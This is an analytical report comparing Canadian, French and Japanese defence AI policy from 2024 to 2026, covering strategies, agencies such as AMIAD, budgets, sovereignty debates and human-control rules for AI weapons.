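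The claim that all AI was narrow was already doubtful in March 2024, when one model, GPT-4, could draft a contract, write code and explain a medical scan report. The department acknowledged generative AI's breakthroughs and its possible use in scientific research (pp. 4 and 5). Yet in a table comparing humans with machines, officials wrote that AI "cannot learn across problems" or use facts from outside its training data. But commercial chatbots were already searching the web and answering questions about documents that users had just given them.

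### Ships' engines and dress rules

The strategy mentions dozens of possible uses of AI, including war games, bomb disposal robots, facial recognition, supply chains and predicting troop and fleet movements (p. 6). The published text omits an annex with a fuller list. Officials described two modest projects in detail.

In one, the navy asked government scientists in 2018 whether sensor data could predict breakdowns at sea (p. 3). Sensors on its ships record the state of the machinery every half second. The scientists took three years of readings from four systems, including the main diesel engine and the gearbox, and averaged them over five-minute periods. They labelled each period as normal or as leading up to a failure, and checked the failures against repair logs. They trained autoencoders, neural networks that compress data and rebuild it. A network trained on readings from a healthy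 engine rebuilds faulty readings badly, so the size of the error can be used to trigger an alarm.

The software could predict the need for repairs up to a week ahead 75 percent of the time. It also raised false alarms, but the department didn't publish how many, and the tool's usefulness depends largely on that number. If an engine failed in one week out of fifty and the software also raised an alarm in a tenth of the healthy weeks, about seven in every eight alarms would be false, and crews would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

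The other project is a chatbot that finds the relevant passage when someone asks about military dress rules (p. 16). Its developers reported accuracy of over 90 percent, but had used it only in tests. A tool like this saves time and is a low-risk way for staff to get used to AI, but it does not fundamentally transform warfare.

### Governance, ethics and staff

The department acknowledged that it was "not yet positioned to adopt and take advantage of AI", because each part of the forces was working on AI separately, without a common plan (p. 2). Staff who owned data were reluctant to share it, and spending had gone mainly to hardware (p. 14).

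Officials grouped their remedies into five lines of effort: fielding AI, managing change, ethics and trust, talent, and partnerships. The main new body would be an AI Centre to give advice, test tools, share successful projects and write common rules (pp. 12 and 13). Officials also wanted decisions on AI to be made at the "lowest appropriate level" so that units could experiment (p. 15). These two aims conflict, because a centre that sets standards for everyone can easily become another office whose approval units need. The strategy's success may depend on which aim takes priority, and officials left that decision to a later governance model.

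The firmest ethical rule is that uses of AI involving lethal force "must always retain the human in the loop" (p. 8). This usually means that a person must approve each attack, which is stricter than only requiring that a person supervise the machine and be able to stop it. The rule could be hard to reconcile with the NORAD plan, under which command systems need to "operate at machine speed" against fast missiles. Shooting down a missile might not count as lethal force, since nobody is aboard, but the department didn't settle the question. It also promised a risk framework covering privacy, bias and safety, and said that staff should give ethical problems the same weight as technical ones (pp. 17 to 19).

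The staffing problems may be harder to fix. Members of the forces with AI skills described their specialism as "career limiting", and some left because promotion meant giving up technical work (p. 20). The department proposed more flexible careers, exchanges with companies and universities, training during working hours and a technical reserve in which civilian experts could serve part-time. It would compete with private employers for all of these people. The forces as a whole were short-handed and, according to the defence policy, are not expected to reach their authorised strength until 2032 (p. 19), two years after they are supposed to be AI-enabled. AI that took over routine paperwork would therefore help Canada more than it would help a fully staffed military.

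### Keeping pace with allies

China is the only rival the AI strategy names. The strategy says China has announced plans for "global AI dominance by 2030" (p. 2) and warns more generally that AI is getting cheaper for potential adversaries (p. iii). It doesn't describe what China's forces are doing with AI or what Canada should do if China pulls ahead.

The department worried more about keeping up with Canada's allies. Matthews and Eyre wrote in the foreword (p. iii) that Canada had to move quickly to keep sharing a common picture of operations with them, or its forces would lose "credibility and relevance". In NORAD, for example, Canadian and American officers work from the same radar data. If American software sorts that data and proposes a response in seconds, a Canadian unit that needs ten minutes to do the same work can no longer take part in the decision. Canada therefore has to adopt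 AI at roughly the American pace, whatever Canadians think of the technology, to maintain interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces to exchange data and act together.

Officials aimed for superiority over adversaries but only "technological parity" with allies (p. 10). They planned to work on shared datasets and standards with NATO and the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Canada, the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

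NATO's commitments on military AI are mostly about responsible use. In October 2021 its members agreed on six principles: lawfulness, accountability, traceability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024 to account for generative AI. The principles are political commitments that each member applies through its own laws. Canada's defence department committed to building them into its standards (p. 19).

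Using an ally's AI is difficult even when both countries share the same principles. If an American model identifies a target and a Canadian officer acts on it, Canada is responsible for the attack but may have no access to the model or its training data. The department recognised that AI-enabled information from allies would need checking against Canadian law and policy (p. 10), but didn't explain how an officer could do this in the time available.

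### What had happened by late 2026

The department set up the AI Centre in the summer of 2024, within a few months of promising it. *Enabling the Defence Team for an AI-driven future* (Defence Stories, 5 June 2026), from the department's in-house news service, describes the centre's work so far. Two years after its creation, the centre was still "evolving to enable and govern" the use of AI. It was producing guides, case studies and risk frameworks, running an annual conference and keeping an inventory of AI projects so that units didn't duplicate one another's work. The inventory directly addresses the complaint about fragmentation. But the article doesn't identify any weapon, sensor or command system that the centre had helped bring into service, and it gives no figures for budget, staff or contracts.

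After a conference in Ottawa, the defence researcher Salt (2025) wrote in *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Defence* that the centre was "an excellent first step" but only the beginning, and that debates "must eventually translate into tangible outputs". He thought government contracting was too rigid for AI, since a contract written for the AI of 2025 would be inadequate by 2035. Secrecy rules were also keeping staff from using sensitive data with commercial tools such as Microsoft's Copilot. The June 2026 article is the closest to an official answer, and it lists outputs, though most of them are guidance.

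Salt was otherwise fairly optimistic. He argued that AI is "an equalizer of sorts" because it gives every state a similar starting point. That is plausible for cheap drones and chatbots, but less so for frontier AI, because a few American and Chinese companies have most of the computing power and Canada's armed forces must rent or buy what others build.

Independent review of Canada's military AI has been slow. The Department of National Defence's *Audit and Evaluation Reports*, a list last updated on 29 July 2026, contains no title about AI. The closest is a November 2023 evaluation of how the department uses data, which predates the AI strategy. An outside body may review the department's use of AI first. On 27 October 2025, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, a watchdog with wide access to secret files, told ministers that it was examining AI in national security and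 intelligence work, according to its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025). The department had promised in its AI strategy to respond to guidance from the agency.

Of the later papers, the Department of National Defence's *Canada's Defence Industrial Strategy* (2026) says the most about AI. Ministers launched it on 17 February 2026, according to Defence Stories' *MND Message* (2026). The strategy calls AI and quantum computing "game-changing on the battlefield". It lists AI, alongside secure cloud computing and quantum technology, among the "sovereign capabilities" that Canada should build at home where it can. It also warns that foreign suppliers can restrict access to the software updates that modern equipment needs. Ministers wrote that events had overturned old assumptions about imperial conquest, peace in Europe and "the resilience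 of old alliances". They gave Russia's war and the pandemic as the causes, and did not include AI.

In 2024, officials wanted AI mainly to keep up with the United States, and the AI strategy mentioned "sovereign AI foundations" only in passing (p. 8). By 2026, ministers also wanted to protect Canada from depending on foreign suppliers, chiefly the United States. The two aims are partly compatible. Canada could run American models on computers it controls and keep control of its data, but it would then depend on American companies for the models, which improve faster than the other parts.

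Funding has grown, though little of it is identifiably for AI. Ministers assigned C$6.6 billion of the C$81.8 billion in new defence funding to the industrial strategy. BOREALIS, a new bureau meant to speed up defence research, received an initial C$68.2 million over three years for fields including AI, quantum technology and cyber security. A new centre for drone research received C$105 million over the same period.

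In 2024 the government expected defence spending to reach 1.76 percent of GDP in 2029–30. Spending had already reached 2 percent in 2025–26, according to the Department of National Defence's *2025-26 Departmental Results Report*, published on 6 November 2026. Officials attributed the faster increase to a worsening security environment, which they said included "evolving technologies".

### The two 2024 papers against the five tests

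The AI strategy is the first of the national papers to name general AI. It defines general AI clearly, but only to exclude it from its scope. The defence policy, where general AI would matter more, doesn't mention it.

Neither the defence policy nor the AI strategy gives a dated forecast of AI. The defence policy comes closest by placing AI-assisted hacking and disinformation "in the near future", but that phrase is too vague for the forecast to be proved wrong. The 2030 target in the AI strategy is a deadline for the department's own project. China also has a target for 2030, but officials offered no view on whether China would meet it.

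Both papers fail this test, although the defence policy does drop a core planning assumption. Mélanie Joly, then foreign minister, wrote in her introduction that Canada could no longer rely on its geography for protection (p. vi). She also described AI as one of the challenges making the world's security crisis worse, which comes closer to passing than anything in the Australian papers. But she attributed the loss of protection to rivals' assertiveness and their spending on armed forces and military technology, and the chapters that follow are about melting ice, submarines and missiles. Ministers also expected "technological disruption" to make planning harder (p. 14), and responded by promising a defence review every four years, whereas Australia had chosen every two. In the AI strategy, officials instead committed to the assumption that defence "will always be a fundamentally human endeavour"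 (p. 8), whatever the tools.

Neither Canada's 2024 defence policy nor its military AI strategy sets aside money specifically for AI. The defence policy allots C$18.4 billion to helicopters but has no budget line for AI. The AI strategy has no budget, although officials said that AI is a "defence capability enabler that requires funding" (p. 15).

The defence policy describes enemies using AI and proposes a new Cyber Command, but it contains no plan for AI that escapes control or for a rival's sudden lead. The AI strategy perhaps deserves partial credit for a proposal on page 19 to work with other countries on "open channels for communication" about accidents, unexpected behaviour and the effects of AI systems interacting with each other. Such interactions can do damage even when each system works as designed. In May 2010, automated trading programs reacting to one another helped drive US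 share prices sharply down and back up within about half an hour. Two countries' military systems could escalate a conflict in a similar way, and a hotline might give officers a chance to stop them. The department set no date or budget for these channels and named no official responsible.

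## France's defence AI agency since 2024

France's armed forces ministry opened its defence AI agency, the Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD), on 1 May 2024. AMIAD's engineers write software for the forces, which makes its work more practical than that of Canada's AI Centre, which mostly produces guidance. The agency also works with companies and advises the rest of the ministry.

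The agency's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, had worked at Google DeepMind. On 29 January 2025 he answered questions from the defence committee of the National Assembly, the lower house of France's parliament. The transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025), covers why the ministry wanted the agency and what the agency had built in its first nine months.

### Why the ministry hired its own engineers

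The ministry had funded AI for years with few results in the field. The Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, found in *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025, p. 26) that the ministry had spent an average of €100 million a year on AI projects under its previous spending law. Progress between 2018 and 2022 was less clear in defence than in research.

The best-known project was ARTEMIS.IA, a secure platform for processing large amounts of military data. The auditors report that a first version went into service with military intelligence in 2023. One deputy's complaint at the hearing that the project had still produced no concrete results (p. 16) was therefore a little harsh. But Rondepierre, who had conceived the project in 2015, admitted that he had probably been right a little too early (p. 17).

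When Rondepierre took up his post in February 2024, the ministry had already listed about 400 possible uses for AI (p. 17), but it was slow to turn them into working products. He thought the ministry had outsourced too much over recent decades and needed experts who could build AI themselves (p. 3). He called this *ré-arsenalisation*, after the state arsenals that once built France's ships and guns. Secrecy is another reason to do the work in-house. Military data can't circulate freely, and the ministry wants AI for the nuclear deterrent to stay under direct state control.

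AMIAD answers directly to the minister and not to the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), the procurement agency that runs most French weapons programmes. Rondepierre can choose which AI to develop, but he depends on the army, navy and air force for data and users. He described his position as a balancing act (p. 8). The ministry was also planning the Commissariat au numérique de défense, a single body for all its computing. Rondepierre expected AMIAD to join it eventually, with talks possible from the end of 2026, but thought he would still report to the minister (pp. 15 and 16).

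### Staff, money and the computer

The agency started with existing ministry teams, including about fifty experts who began transferring in September 2024. It had 105 staff on 1 January 2025 and expected 115 within months (p. 4). Its target of 300 experts by 2026 meant almost tripling in two years. Rondepierre wanted a tenth of the staff to be serving officers and soldiers, about thirty people by the end of 2026 (p. 11). They would stay two or three years and then return to the forces, giving France some future commanders who know what AI can do.

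Most of AMIAD's staff work at an existing DGA information technology site in Bruz, near Rennes in Brittany. A research team at the École polytechnique in Palaiseau, outside Paris, does more basic work and publishes papers. AMIAD can't match private-sector salaries, so it offers experiences that companies can't. For example, some of its experts have gone to sea on the navy destroyer *Forbin*.

The committee's chair, Jean-Michel Jacques, put spending on defence AI at more than €2 billion by 2030 (p. 2), while Rondepierre spoke of €1.8 billion (p. 5). The higher figure works out to nearly €300 million a year, about three times the old average. Rondepierre said the ministry had chosen not to move all the money to AMIAD, and that many programmes stayed with the DGA. He gave no figure for the agency's own budget. When a deputy asked how much of the €700 million set aside in 2025 for an uncrewed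 combat aircraft would pay for its AI, he couldn't say, because he doesn't run that programme.

The ministry has also bought ASGARD, a classified supercomputer, from the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecoms company Orange. Because it is classified, engineers can use it to train models on secret data that they could never send to a commercial cloud. The ministry announced the purchase in October 2024 and planned to have the computer working by the end of 2025 (p. 6). *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026), an analysis from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reports that ASGARD has been running since September 2025 and calls it Europe's most powerful supercomputer for defence AI.

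The ministry's computing capacity is still small by the standards of the companies that build frontier AI. Rondepierre told the deputies that retraining one large language model for defence would take up the ministry's entire current computer (p. 11). He also warned that the machine the ministry was then buying would be obsolete in a few years. France can therefore adapt other people's models on its own hardware, but the armed forces couldn't build a frontier model themselves.

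The ministry's secrecy rules, which date from the time of paper files in safes (p. 12), may be a tighter limit than computing power. Intelligence reports, tactical data and logistics records sit in separate systems at different levels of classification, and combining them for an AI conflicts with the ministry's security principles and the way it designs its systems. Rondepierre said that his main task for 2025 was to find technical ways to combine them, and that the rules might need attention later.

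### What the agency builds

Rondepierre sorted AMIAD's work by how much time the user has (p. 3). Office AI does the same work for the ministry as it would for any business. A slower kind of military AI helps staff officers plan operations, sift intelligence and organise supplies. Embedded AI runs inside missiles and aircraft and has to respond at once.

Office tools have spread fastest. AMIAD delivered a chatbot for the ministry in 2024, and GenIAI, a platform on the ministry's secure network for translating, summarising and drafting documents, had more than 100,000 users by April 2026, RSIS reported. For the army, the agency worked on defences against drones, and during an exercise on the Larzac plateau, soldiers demonstrated a gun that helps its operator aim (p. 4). For the cyber command, it builds software that detects fake images, video and sound in foreign influence campaigns and helps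 prepare a response (pp. 12 and 13).

AMIAD's most ambitious public project applies reinforcement learning to air combat. A program plays a simulated fight repeatedly and keeps whatever works, which is how AI mastered the game of Go. Rondepierre planned to put such programs into the air force's training simulators and, if they did well there, to fly them in a real aircraft (p. 6), but he wouldn't give a date.

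Electronic warfare is one reason the agency wants this kind of autonomy. In Ukraine both sides jam radio signals almost constantly, so a pilot on the ground can lose contact with a drone just before it strikes. Rondepierre described two ways to keep a commander responsible (p. 14). The commander can approve the shot, which needs a working radio link. Where jamming makes that impossible, the commander can set in advance the conditions under which the machine may fire. Canada's rule that a human must stay in the loop for lethal force would be hard to reconcile with the second method.

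AMIAD is also behind Pendragon, a project to form a combat unit of autonomous robots. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026), an interview with the agency's deputy technical director, Alain Droniou, reported that the ministry was using AI from the French company Mistral for Pendragon, for planning naval missions and for drafting arms contracts.

Mistral is the ministry's main supplier of language models. In January 2026 the ministry announced a framework agreement, which AMIAD manages, giving the forces access to the company's models. A year earlier, Rondepierre had explained that Mistral was attractive for its French roots and international reputation, and that the forces could offer it problems few other customers have, such as interpreting hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light and can help distinguish a camouflage net from real leaves (p. 7).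 He didn't want to turn Mistral into a defence company, because that would distract it from its main business. This is sensible, since civilian customers then pay for most of the research, but it also means that the French forces will fall behind if Mistral falls behind its American and Chinese rivals.

### One project, from data to ship

The French navy's *Stratégie d’Intelligence Artificielle pour la Guerre Navale* (2025, p. 11) contains the clearest published example of how data becomes a tool that a French unit uses. The navy's own data and AI centre built the system, not AMIAD, but the navy wants both to be central to the next stage.

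A warship produces data in several closed systems that were not designed to share it. One runs the ship, another runs its sensors and weapons, and a third carries orders and reports. The navy's centre therefore built an extra computer, the *data hub embarqué* (onboard data hub), to collect data from all of them. Specialists check and label the data so that a program can learn, for example, which readings came before a breakdown. Developers and data scientists use the labelled data to write and train software, which the navy sends to its ships. New data from the ships then goes into the next version.

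Combining the systems helps because one reading can mean several things. An odd value from a pump may be a sign of wear or an early sign of a cyber attack, or it may help explain what is happening around the ship (p. 6). Sailors first used the hub to track shipping across a whole theatre of operations. They liked it enough to ask for more tools and to want to make their own (p. 12).

The navy went from nothing to a prototype on several combat units in a little over two years. It reports that the tools brought operational gains but gives no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how large they were. It next aims to turn a sailor's request into working software within days (p. 14). That would be an advantage against an enemy who keeps changing tactics, as would the in-flight retraining in the AUKUS drone trials.

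### How the navy turns policy into doctrine

The hub is the first step in a longer plan called SIGNAL. The navy divides the relationship between sailors and machines into stages (pp. 4 and 8). Around 2020, people processed the data by hand. By 2025, machines did part of the work and people checked it. The navy wants people to be "over the loop" between 2030 and 2035, supervising machines accurate enough to run by themselves.

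This is bolder than Canada's position, and the navy justifies it by citing opponents who combine drone swarms with autonomous weapons. Much of the plan concerns information processing, where supervision is less controversial than in firing weapons. But the navy also expects the time-critical algorithms of its combat systems to work on the new model by 2035 (p. 5). It doesn't say whether an officer will still approve each shot.

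On page 9, the navy says it is hurrying because of the "risque de déclassement", the risk of a lasting fall in rank, a fear that is common in French defence debate. It proposes a smaller change in strategy than that term suggests. It would add proven civilian technology to the fleet France already plans to have, including a new aircraft carrier, new missile submarines and a new patrol aircraft. The navy asks for these to be easy to upgrade but doesn't address whether AI might make any of them a poor buy.

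The plan sets deadlines for the navy's own ships and software but does not forecast what AI will be able to do by then. The navy names quantum technology as the next major upheaval (p. 11) and lists others on page 15, including faster chips, laser communications, drones and data storage in synthetic DNA. The strategy does not mention general AI, which is an odd omission given that general AI is the stated goal of the leading AI companies and that the strategy covers even DNA storage.

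### "Prendre date" or fall behind

Jacques opened the 2025 hearing by quoting Sébastien Lecornu, then the armed forces minister: "Soit l'armée française prend date, soit elle décroche" (roughly, "Either the French military stakes its claim to the future, or it falls behind") (p. 2). Lecornu presented AI as deciding whether France would remain among the leading military powers. The ministry's declared ambition was to be first in Europe and among the top three in the world (p. 6).

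Rondepierre agreed that AI was a "véritable rupture" (a genuine break), and said he worked on the principle that everything people can imagine will happen. The products he listed were a chatbot, a gun with assisted aiming and a detector of fake videos. All of them help people do existing jobs better, which fits the enabler view of AI.

The list should not be held against Rondepierre, because the agency was nine months old and it makes sense for a new organisation to start with something that works. He also declined to discuss some of the cyber work in public, and said little about AI for the nuclear deterrent. Still, his answers about money were consistent with the list. Jean-Louis Thiériot, a conservative deputy, asked him whether France risked falling behind because it couldn't afford to keep up (p. 11). Rondepierre replied that the difference in scale was a given and that France had to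 make do. He had already told another deputy that his resources were sufficient for his mission (p. 10).

That answer is reasonable if the mission is to give French forces useful software. It fits less well with Lecornu's line, because an official who expected AI to settle the ranking of the great powers would struggle to call a budget far below the American and Chinese ones sufficient.

### Sovereignty and speed, to late 2026

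Since the hearing, French debate has been mostly about who controls the technology. A state has sovereign AI if it controls the data, computing power and models without depending on foreign suppliers, and by that definition France doesn't have it. ASGARD runs under French control, but an American company designed it and its chips come from Nvidia, which is also American. Rondepierre told the deputies that Nvidia had a near-monopoly and that France had to buy from it (p. 19). RSIS concluded that France could achieve "operational autonomy" for its forces but was unlikely to achieve full technological independence. *Palantir, cloud et IA militaire, les nouvelles dépendances de la défense française*, an article from the engineering publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats dependence on American technology as a central issue for the forces' freedom of action.

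Arcadia, the forces' planned command software, has become the main test of French intentions. It is France's answer to Maven, an AI command system that the American company Palantir built and NATO uses. France took Arcadia to NATO exercises in June 2026, according to Euronews' *Manœuvres de l'OTAN* (2026). Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026) reported that in October the chief of the defence staff said France could rely on neither China nor the United States to master its data.

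Developing its own command software, Arcadia, will take France longer than adopting Maven, which NATO commanders already have. The forces showed Arcadia to journalists on 29 September 2026, but it won't enter service before the end of 2027, according to Lausson (2026), in *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »*. If command software improves as quickly as the models inside it, France may spend the next year catching up with today's Maven and still be behind. But a country that adopts Maven now will find it harder to leave later, once its staff and data depend on it.

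France's pursuit of independence also makes cooperation with allies harder. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reported that Arcadia, which involves Mistral and the defence companies Thales and Safran, failed to win European Union money because Brussels found it too French for the time being. France could bring in more European partners to share the costs, but would then have to share decisions about the software. The ministry has, however, started to seek more international cooperation. Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l’IA de défense* (2026) reported that an international centre for defence AI is due to open in Rennes in summer 2027, where several allied countries will develop and evaluate military AI and make their systems work together.

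In November 2025, during this debate, the government replaced Emmanuel Chiva with Patrick Pailloux as head of the DGA. Chiva was an entrepreneur with a background in AI, while Pailloux had run the national cybersecurity agency and the technical operations of the foreign intelligence service. RSIS read the change as a shift from experimenting with AI to securing it and making it a permanent part of the forces. This reading fits Pailloux's career, but it relies heavily on one appointment.

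Pailloux's actions since then look more like continuity. The DGA is rewriting its standard contract clauses to make manufacturers deliver open systems that can take in AI from start-ups and AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). Chiva had also wanted to bring in start-ups. The change could matter a lot, because AMIAD's software is of little use if the maker of a radar or an aircraft won't let anyone else connect to it. Australia's reviewers recommended open architecture for similar reasons in 2023.

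In Daily Euronaval's *3 questions à Patrick Pailloux* (2026), an interview for a naval trade fair that November, Pailloux said that technological disruption was accelerating and that France had to rethink its weapons and develop them faster. He gave AI as one example, along with drones, electronic warfare and cyber security. He described carriers, nuclear submarines and frigates as essential to France's strategic autonomy.

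### The tests on money and danger

By 2024, France had put more identifiable money into military AI than Australia or Canada had, but it doesn't clearly pass the spending test. The €2 billion is about half of one percent of the €413 billion in the military spending law for 2024 to 2030. The new aircraft carrier will cost around €10 billion. The ministry also spends more on ordinary computing than on AI. The Commissariat au numérique de défense buys €1.3 billion of goods and services a year, according to La Lettre's *Les entreprises du Cercle de l'arbalète se positionnent sur les marchés* (2026), which is more than four times the yearly average for AI.

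Arcadia could change this result. La Lettre's *Thales* (2026), an article about the competition for its contracts, estimates that the programme will cost billions of euros, close to the cost of a class of warships. But that sum would cover a whole command system, of which AI is one part, and it is a press estimate rather than budgeted money, with the contracts not yet settled. If ministers fund the programme and publish how much of the money is for AI, France will have a good case for a pass.

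AMIAD does worse at addressing the dangers of general AI. None of the tasks that Rondepierre described involves watching for general AI or preparing for it, and nobody at the hearing mentioned it by name. Deputy Bernard Chaix came closest when he raised DeepSeek, a Chinese model that had just matched the latest version of ChatGPT at what he said was a much lower cost (p. 17). A rival's sudden progress is the sort of event a defence ministry might want to discuss, but Chaix asked how the agency would remain competitive, and Rondepierre talked about recruitment and Nvidia's chips.

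He also called it "illusoire" (illusory) to think that the technologies AMIAD works on could escape their makers' control, because engineers know exactly what their systems do and can explain it (p. 14). That may be true of software that helps a gunner aim, but it isn't true of large language models, which learn their behaviour from data and regularly surprise the people who train them. Many of the people who train AMIAD's language models work outside the agency, at Mistral.

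Some of the agency's work would still be useful in a crisis. It audits outside AI tools for security and "alignement", meaning whether a model does what its users intend (p. 20). It wants to be able to work independently if foreign companies stop releasing open models. It also studies how adversaries might use autonomous weapons that France doesn't develop (p. 9). The audits address part of the risk, because a model with hidden aims or a planted flaw would be dangerous. But they cover only the tools that the ministry means to use, so they would give no warning of a breakthrough in a foreign laboratory. AMIAD has the experts to look for one, and the minister could assign them this work without creating a new body.

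## Japan's defence AI policy since July 2024

On 2 July 2024, two months after France opened AMIAD, Japan's Ministry of Defense published its first AI policy, the *Basic Policy on Promoting the Utilization of AI* (2024). Like Canada's, it is a departmental policy. Officials wanted to give the ministry's scattered AI projects a common direction and to let companies, voters and foreign armed forces know what to expect (pp. 3 and 4).

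The policy supports three papers that the Cabinet approved on 16 December 2022, sixteen days after ChatGPT came out. The National Security Strategy covers diplomacy and the economy as well as defence, the National Defense Strategy sets goals for the armed forces, and the Defense Buildup Program lists what to buy. Ministers promised about ¥43 trillion over five years, including about ¥5 trillion for long-range missiles and ¥1 trillion for uncrewed systems. They also decided that Japan should have missiles able to hit bases in an attacker's territory, a sharp break with its postwar restraint. AI had a smaller role, in drones, command systems and research on decision aids for commanders (p. 7 of the AI policy).

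### A shrinking population and new ways of fighting

Minoru Kihara, then defence minister, gave two reasons for the AI policy on the day it came out (Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara*, 2024). The first was that new ways of fighting had emerged, such as asymmetric cyber attacks and AI that helps commanders make decisions. The second was that Japan's population was shrinking and ageing, so the forces had to use people more efficiently.

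The Japan News' *Japan’s Defence Ministry to use AI to search for targets* (2024) presented Japan's defence AI policy mainly as a way to save manpower. In March 2025, about a tenth of the posts in the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), Japan's military, were empty. Canada's forces are also short of people, but Canada expects to reach full strength by 2032. Japan has little hope of that, because the people who could enlist in the 2030s have already been born and there are fewer of them each year.

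Japan's shrinking population gives the ministry a reason to buy AI, however the technology is expected to develop. Even modest software for translating documents or ordering spare parts frees staff for other work. This fits the enabler view, since the jobs stay the same and fewer people do them. The same reasoning could extend beyond that view, because population would no longer limit the size of Japan's forces if machines could do most of the jobs that the country can't fill.

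Drones alone won't achieve this. Ono (2026), a researcher at the ministry's National Institute for Defense Studies, noted in a talk on war and technological progress that each drone still needs its own operator. A force saves people only when AI lets one operator manage several. AI also creates jobs that are hard to fill. The policy calls for data specialists, engineers and project leaders (p. 19), and officials thought it unrealistic for SDF members to handle all the AI work themselves (p. 21). They have paid outside advisers since fiscal 2020 and hired analysts from the private sector since fiscal 2021. (Japan's fiscal year starts in April.)

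### The seven fields

The ministry chose seven fields in which to concentrate its use of AI (pp. 8 and 9). The table gives an example of each and lists what the ministry asked for under the same headings two years later, in its budget request for fiscal 2027 (August 2026, p. 26). "No sum yet" marks items that the ministry left to be costed later in the budget process. Some of the sums listed may also grow.

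| Field | Example in the 2024 policy | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and identifying targets | Sorting radar tracks and satellite images | AI for ships' lookout cameras (no sum yet) |
| Collecting and analysing information | Sifting social media and radio signals | Forecasting services for intelligence staff (¥3 billion); research on a "tactical AI satellite" (no sum yet) |
| Command and control | Proposing courses of action to a commander | Decision support for the joint command; a platform for running several AI models (no sums yet) |
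| Logistics | Predicting repairs and demand for parts | Forecasting demand for supplies (¥300 million) |
| Uncrewed systems | Steering drones and teaming them with crewed equipment | A drone to fly with the next fighter (¥9.7 billion) |
| Cyber security | Spotting unusual behaviour on a network | Collecting data on threats in real time (no sum yet) |
| Office work | Routine paperwork | A system for protecting secrets (no sum yet); AI tools for a research institute (¥10 million) |

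The examples in the middle column are all tasks that armed forces already do. Command and control could matter most in a war, because a commander who receives good options sooner can act before the enemy does. But officials didn't rank it above the other fields, which include paperwork.

The ministry was also at an early stage in preparing its data and systems for AI. It had begun building the data systems it needs to train AI only in fiscal 2023, and the policy acknowledges that some work would have to move from paper to digital data (p. 16). The land, sea and air forces each had their own information systems, which the ministry planned to merge into a shared cloud as the old ones were due for replacement (p. 17).

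### What AI can't do, and what it mustn't decide

Officials described AI as a program that finds patterns in data and applies them to a question to give an answer that seems correct (p. 6). In their view, AI struggles in situations without precedent because it has no data to learn from. It also can't take in everything going on around people and work out what the problem is, so people have to do that first. From these two limits, the ministry derived four conditions for a task to be suitable for AI (p. 7). People must have identified the problem, a right answer must exist, AI must be able to find it, and there must be enough good data.

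A war would meet few of these conditions. Japan hasn't fought one since 1945, and an enemy would deliberately try things that Japanese forces had never seen. Officials recognised that the ministry has far less data than civilian companies (p. 22). They suggested holding exercises to collect more, and funding research on AI that generates its own training data within given rules. That method worked for Go, where the rules never change, but it is less reliable preparation for an opponent who can do things the simulation's rules don't allow.

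The policy is firmer about who decides. Under the policy, AI only supports human judgement, and the ministry must ensure human involvement wherever it uses AI (p. 8). But the policy doesn't define involvement, so the term could cover both a commander who studies an AI's plan for an hour and rewrites half of it and one who has ten seconds to press a button.

### "It has been pointed out"

In the policy's boldest sentence, on page 6, officials wrote that companies are innovating quickly, that foreign militaries are adopting AI, and that "the possibility has been pointed out" that AI will decide the shape of warfare in the near future. They added that people also describe AI as a "game changer", but didn't name anyone who holds either view.

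*Shiteki sarete iru* ("it has been pointed out") is a stock phrase in Japanese official writing, so the wording alone is weak evidence that the ministry was unwilling to vouch for the claim. Better evidence is that elsewhere on the page the ministry stated AI's limits as plain facts, without attribution. It also presented the other large claims about AI as hearsay, including that generative AI could greatly change how people work and live (p. 2) and that AI will transform society (p. 28).

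The policy does not depend on the claim about warfare either. If it did, officials would have needed to explain which kinds of fighting AI would decide, roughly when, and what Japan should do if China developed such AI first. The last page instead warns that the ministry must use AI to become efficient or it will fall behind and remain "inefficient" and old-fashioned, which is a concern about bad management rather than about losing a war.

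The Cabinet had been less guarded in the National Defense Strategy, stating as its own view that advances in science and technology were fundamentally changing security and that countries were developing technologies that could transform warfare. The AI policy quotes this passage on pages 2 and 3 and applies it to AI, though the passage concerns advanced technology in general.

By August 2026 the ministry had stopped hedging. The AI section of its budget request opened with the need to prepare for "an era in which AI sways the outcome of battle" (p. 26), without attributing this view to anyone. AI was also the first of the request's nine priorities, under "new ways of fighting", whereas the previous year's request, for fiscal 2026, had put it near the end, among "common foundations" such as research and personnel. But the seven fields hadn't changed, and the section still ended with office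 systems.

### How the ministry reviews AI weapons

In the 2024 policy, the Ministry of Defense promised to write its own rules for developing equipment that uses AI (p. 24). It published them in June 2025, a month after parliament passed a law to promote civilian AI. The resulting *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* sets out up to three steps for each project.

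Officials first ask whether the AI's output affects any part of the system that can destroy something. If it doesn't, the project is low-risk, and the office running it checks its own work. If it does, the project goes to a legal and policy review before it starts. The reviewers, who include legal experts and the offices responsible, ask whether the forces could use the system in line with international humanitarian law, including whether it could tell military targets from civilian ones and avoid excessive harm to civilians. They also ask whether it would be a lethal weapon that operates completely without human involvement. If the system couldn't be used lawfully or would be such a weapon, the ministry cancels the project.

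A project that passes becomes a high-risk system and goes to a technical review by the ministry's AI specialists, who can consult outside experts. They check it against seven requirements, covering the operator's responsibility, the operator's understanding of the system, bias, transparency, reliability, safety and compliance with the law. They repeat the review at several points, such as before the ministry approves the design, begins testing or puts the system into operation.

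The ministry's overview of the guidelines, *責任あるAI適用ガイドライン策定の意義* (2025), lists a combat-support uncrewed surface vessel among its AI projects, with research running from fiscal 2024 to 2030. Officials may treat the vessel as a special case because the research began before the guidelines existed, but it illustrates how the guidelines' steps would apply.

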